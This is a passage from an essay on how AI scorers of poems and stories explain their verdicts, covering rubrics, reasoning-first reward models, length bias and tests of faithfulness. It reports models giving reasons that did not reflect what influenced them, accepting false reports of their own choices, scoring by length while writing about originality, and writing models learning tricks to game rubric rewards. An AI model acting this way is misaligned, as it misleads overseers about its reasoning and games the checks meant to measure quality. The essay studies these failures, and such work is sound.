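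In a related test, reported in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers changed the labels attached to summaries and examined how models explained their judgments of the summaries. The models often gave reasons that did not reflect what had influenced them. Asking for more structured reasoning reduced the problem, but the paper covers only summaries and gives no margins of error.

Wu also tested whether fifteen models would detect a false report of their own choices. Each model picked the better of two answers and gave a reason, and Wu then calmly told it that it had picked the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. When Wu repeated the test without letting the models write a reason first, four accepted the false report significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7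 per cent. Some models seem to identify their earlier choice mainly by rereading their explanation.

Another way to test an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone predict the model's other verdicts. If a scorer explains that it preferred the poem about snow for its short last line, a reader who knows this should be better able to predict its score for a version with a longer last line. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to another, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

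Figures from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) show that such tests need careful reading. With explanations from GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, the judge's share of correct predictions rose from 44.5 to 58.6 per cent on one set of questions. But the judge could decline to guess, and the explanations mainly made it guess more often. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 73.3 to 76.8 per cent. On another set, which reversed something the original question had taken for granted, this accuracy fell slightly. Explanations could also make human readers more willing to predict without making them much more accurate.

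### What a rubric can settle

A developer who distrusts explanations written after the verdict can specify the grounds in advance. A rubric for sonnets about snow might give one point for fourteen lines, two for carrying one image through the poem, two for avoiding stock phrases, and three for a last line that changes how one reads the first. A poem that meets every criterion but the last would earn five of the eight points, a score of 0.625.

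The developer can use the rubric in training by having a model score each new poem on every criterion and using the total as the reward. The writing model then learns to produce poems with higher totals. This has advantages over training on preferences alone, because the developer can see why a poem scored 0.625, give more weight to the last line, or discover that two raters agree about the image and disagree only about what counts as a stock phrase. An author who receives a low score can also respond to specific criticisms.

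But a poem can earn all eight points and still be dull. It might describe snow for thirteen lines, avoid every familiar phrase, and reveal at the end that the snow is ash. A reader who has seen this trick in forty poems may find it mechanical. If the developer adds a criterion against predictable endings, the writing model can learn another trick. Anyone can check the criterion about fourteen lines, but it applies only because the poem is supposed to be a sonnet, so it concerns what Kant calls adherent beauty.

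The annotators for *Beyond Correctness* used a rubric that allows for this problem. Writing that is "well-structured and complete, but predictable", which the guidelines compare to a competent product manual, earns two points out of three. A piece earns the third point only if it shows "genuine creativity" and "stylistic flair". A rater can check whether a story is complete without much taste, but not whether it is creative. To award the top score, raters therefore still need the judgment that a rubric might seem to replace. Adding more detail to the rubric doesn't help because, as Sibley's distinction explains, criteria that are easier to check settle less about whether the writing is good.

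Filling in a rubric doesn't guarantee that its criteria determined the marks, either. A rater may love a poem at once and then give it high marks for everything. Karim's finding that one factor explained most of the variation in five ratings fits this possibility, although some texts may have been better in every respect. One could test a marking model by adding a single stock phrase to a poem. If the marks for imagery and the ending also fall, the rubric does not describe how the model reaches its total.

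A rubric might also change what human raters prefer. The students in Wilson and colleagues' study began to favour posters whose merits they could easily describe, and a rubric directs attention to such merits. Raters with more training may be less affected, as students with more art courses seemed to be. A developer could test for this effect by having some readers choose between poems before seeing the rubric and others after, then asking both groups to choose again a month later.

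### Whether reasoning first makes scorers better

If models' reasons guided their verdicts, one might expect models that reason before judging to judge better. The most accurate reward model in *Beyond Correctness* reasoned first, but the other two reasoning reward models scored only between 50 and 63 per cent in English and Chinese. One of these two also reasoned first and was about the same size as the best model, so something other than reasoning must explain much of the difference in their accuracy.

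The general-purpose models in the same comparison gained nothing from reasoning. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, agreed with the annotators on 48.1 per cent of the English pairs, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which does not reason first, agreed on 68.7 per cent. *RMGAP* (2026), a later test of reward models, found that a leading model that outputs only a score did slightly better on writing than on reasoning (67.7 against 65.9 per cent). Two models that give their verdicts in words did worse on writing than on reasoning (62.4 against 65.7 per cent for one, and 33.0 against 41.8 for the other). *RMGAP* suggests that long texts, with many differences in wording and layout, may distract such models.

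The kind of reasoning may matter more than whether a model reasons at all. Jiang and Chen (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot*, compared three models' rankings of generated artworks with experts' rankings. The models either gave a verdict directly, reasoned step by step as they liked, or followed a two-stage method called ArtCoT. In this method a model first describes the content and style of two pictures and then evaluates them as an art critic would. The correlations with the experts, for pictures with the same subject and style, were:

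| Model | Verdict only | Free reasoning | ArtCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

All three models' rankings matched the experts' less closely with free reasoning and more closely with ArtCoT. Jiang and Chen think that models reasoning freely invent subjective opinions and tend "to 'feel' rather than to 'reason'". Kant holds that a judgment of taste must rest on feeling, but he could agree that such opinions don't help, since a model can write about being moved without feeling anything. The comparison left out pairs on which the experts were evenly split, and all three models are now old. ArtCoT may also work because its steps follow roughly the order in which experts assess pictures. If so, it would improve a model's predictions without giving it an expert's reasons.

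Even a scorer that wrote out its reasons first and always matched the raters might not be using those reasons. Suppose raters usually prefer the longer of two stories because longer stories tend to be more original. A scorer could choose by length alone and write a paragraph about originality each time. Its verdicts would usually match the raters', and the paragraph would often be true of the story it chose.

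*Beyond Correctness* says that its researchers matched texts for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation of about 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would have been similar if each text had been close in length to its partner. Instead, the differences within pairs must have had a standard deviation of at least 1,208. An unusually long text was therefore more likely to be the preferred one, and a scorer could have used length to predict which text was preferred.

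Wu found that scorers rely more on length when they have little else to learn from. Wu randomly reversed some verdicts about chatbot answers before training scorers on them. With 10 per cent reversed, one scorer's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer might not have noticed. As Wu reversed more verdicts, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original verdicts to 0.39 with half reversed, when the verdicts no longer contained any information about quality.

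Researchers need two further tests to show that a scorer's stated reason affects its verdict. In the first, they change the feature that the scorer mentions, such as the originality of a story's ending, while keeping the story the same length, and see whether the reasoning changes accordingly. In the second, they leave the story alone, rewrite the reasoning to say that the ending is stale, and see whether the verdict changes. If the reasoning changes with the ending but the verdict doesn't change with the reasoning, the scorer is describing the story accurately without using that description to reach its verdict.

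### What a scorer could state

The three kinds of explanation need different tests, and a scorer might pass one and fail another:

| Explanation | What a scorer could offer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal report | "The short last line raised the score" | Lengthen the line, keep the rest, and score the poem again |
| Proof | A proof that the poem meets a rubric or gets a certain score, but not that it is beautiful | Check each criterion or repeat the calculation |
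| Pointer | "Listen to how suddenly it stops" | See whether readers notice this and come to enjoy the poem |

The causes of a scorer's verdict are easier to test than the causes of a person's. The woman can't hear the poem about snow for the first time again with a different ending, but researchers can give a scorer a thousand versions, and it retains nothing from the earlier ones unless they let it. They can also examine its calculation. They can therefore treat the scorer's own explanation as a hypothesis and reject it if the tests contradict it.

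They would still have to choose their edits carefully. Lengthening the last line may also spoil its rhythm, and a lower score would then not show which change mattered. Moëll's results suggest that the answer may hold for only one poem, so a scorer could be right that the short line raised this score but wrong that short lines generally raise its scores.

Even if researchers could trace every cause of a score, nobody would have to accept the score as a measure of beauty. A simple scorer might give a line of verse two points for repeating a verb and subtract 0.1 for each word. Withof's line in translation, "The sun streamed forth, as tranquillity streams from virtue", has nine words and scores 1.1. So does "The tap dripped on, as interest drips from thrift." Anyone can follow both calculations without having to conclude that either line is beautiful, or that the two are equally beautiful.

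A better scorer would tell the two lines apart, but its calculation would prove only that a line gets a certain score, not that the line is beautiful. If the scorer had a good record, the score would also be a reason to expect that people similar to the original raters would enjoy the line. A reader who found the line preachy could accept all of this without contradicting herself. The calculation in a large neural network is also far too long for anyone to follow, so even to explain what caused the score, researchers would have to summarize the calculation and then test the summary.

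Pointers are the most promising kind of explanation for someone who wants to judge a poem for herself. To test them, researchers could give the same poem to three groups of readers, one with the scorer's comment, one with a comment on a random feature, and one with no comment. They would ask the readers what they noticed and whether they found the poem beautiful, then ask again a month later without repeating the comments. If readers who received the scorer's comment liked the poem more at first but not later, the comment may have influenced them as the students' reasons influenced their choice of posters. If they still heard the sudden ending and still enjoyed it, the comment would have done what Kant asks of a critic.

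A scorer could pass this test without feeling pleasure, and even if the feature it mentioned had not affected its score. For example, it might rank the poem highly for its length and then write a comment about the last line that readers find illuminating. The editor could use that comment when rereading the poem, but should not treat it as an explanation of the score.
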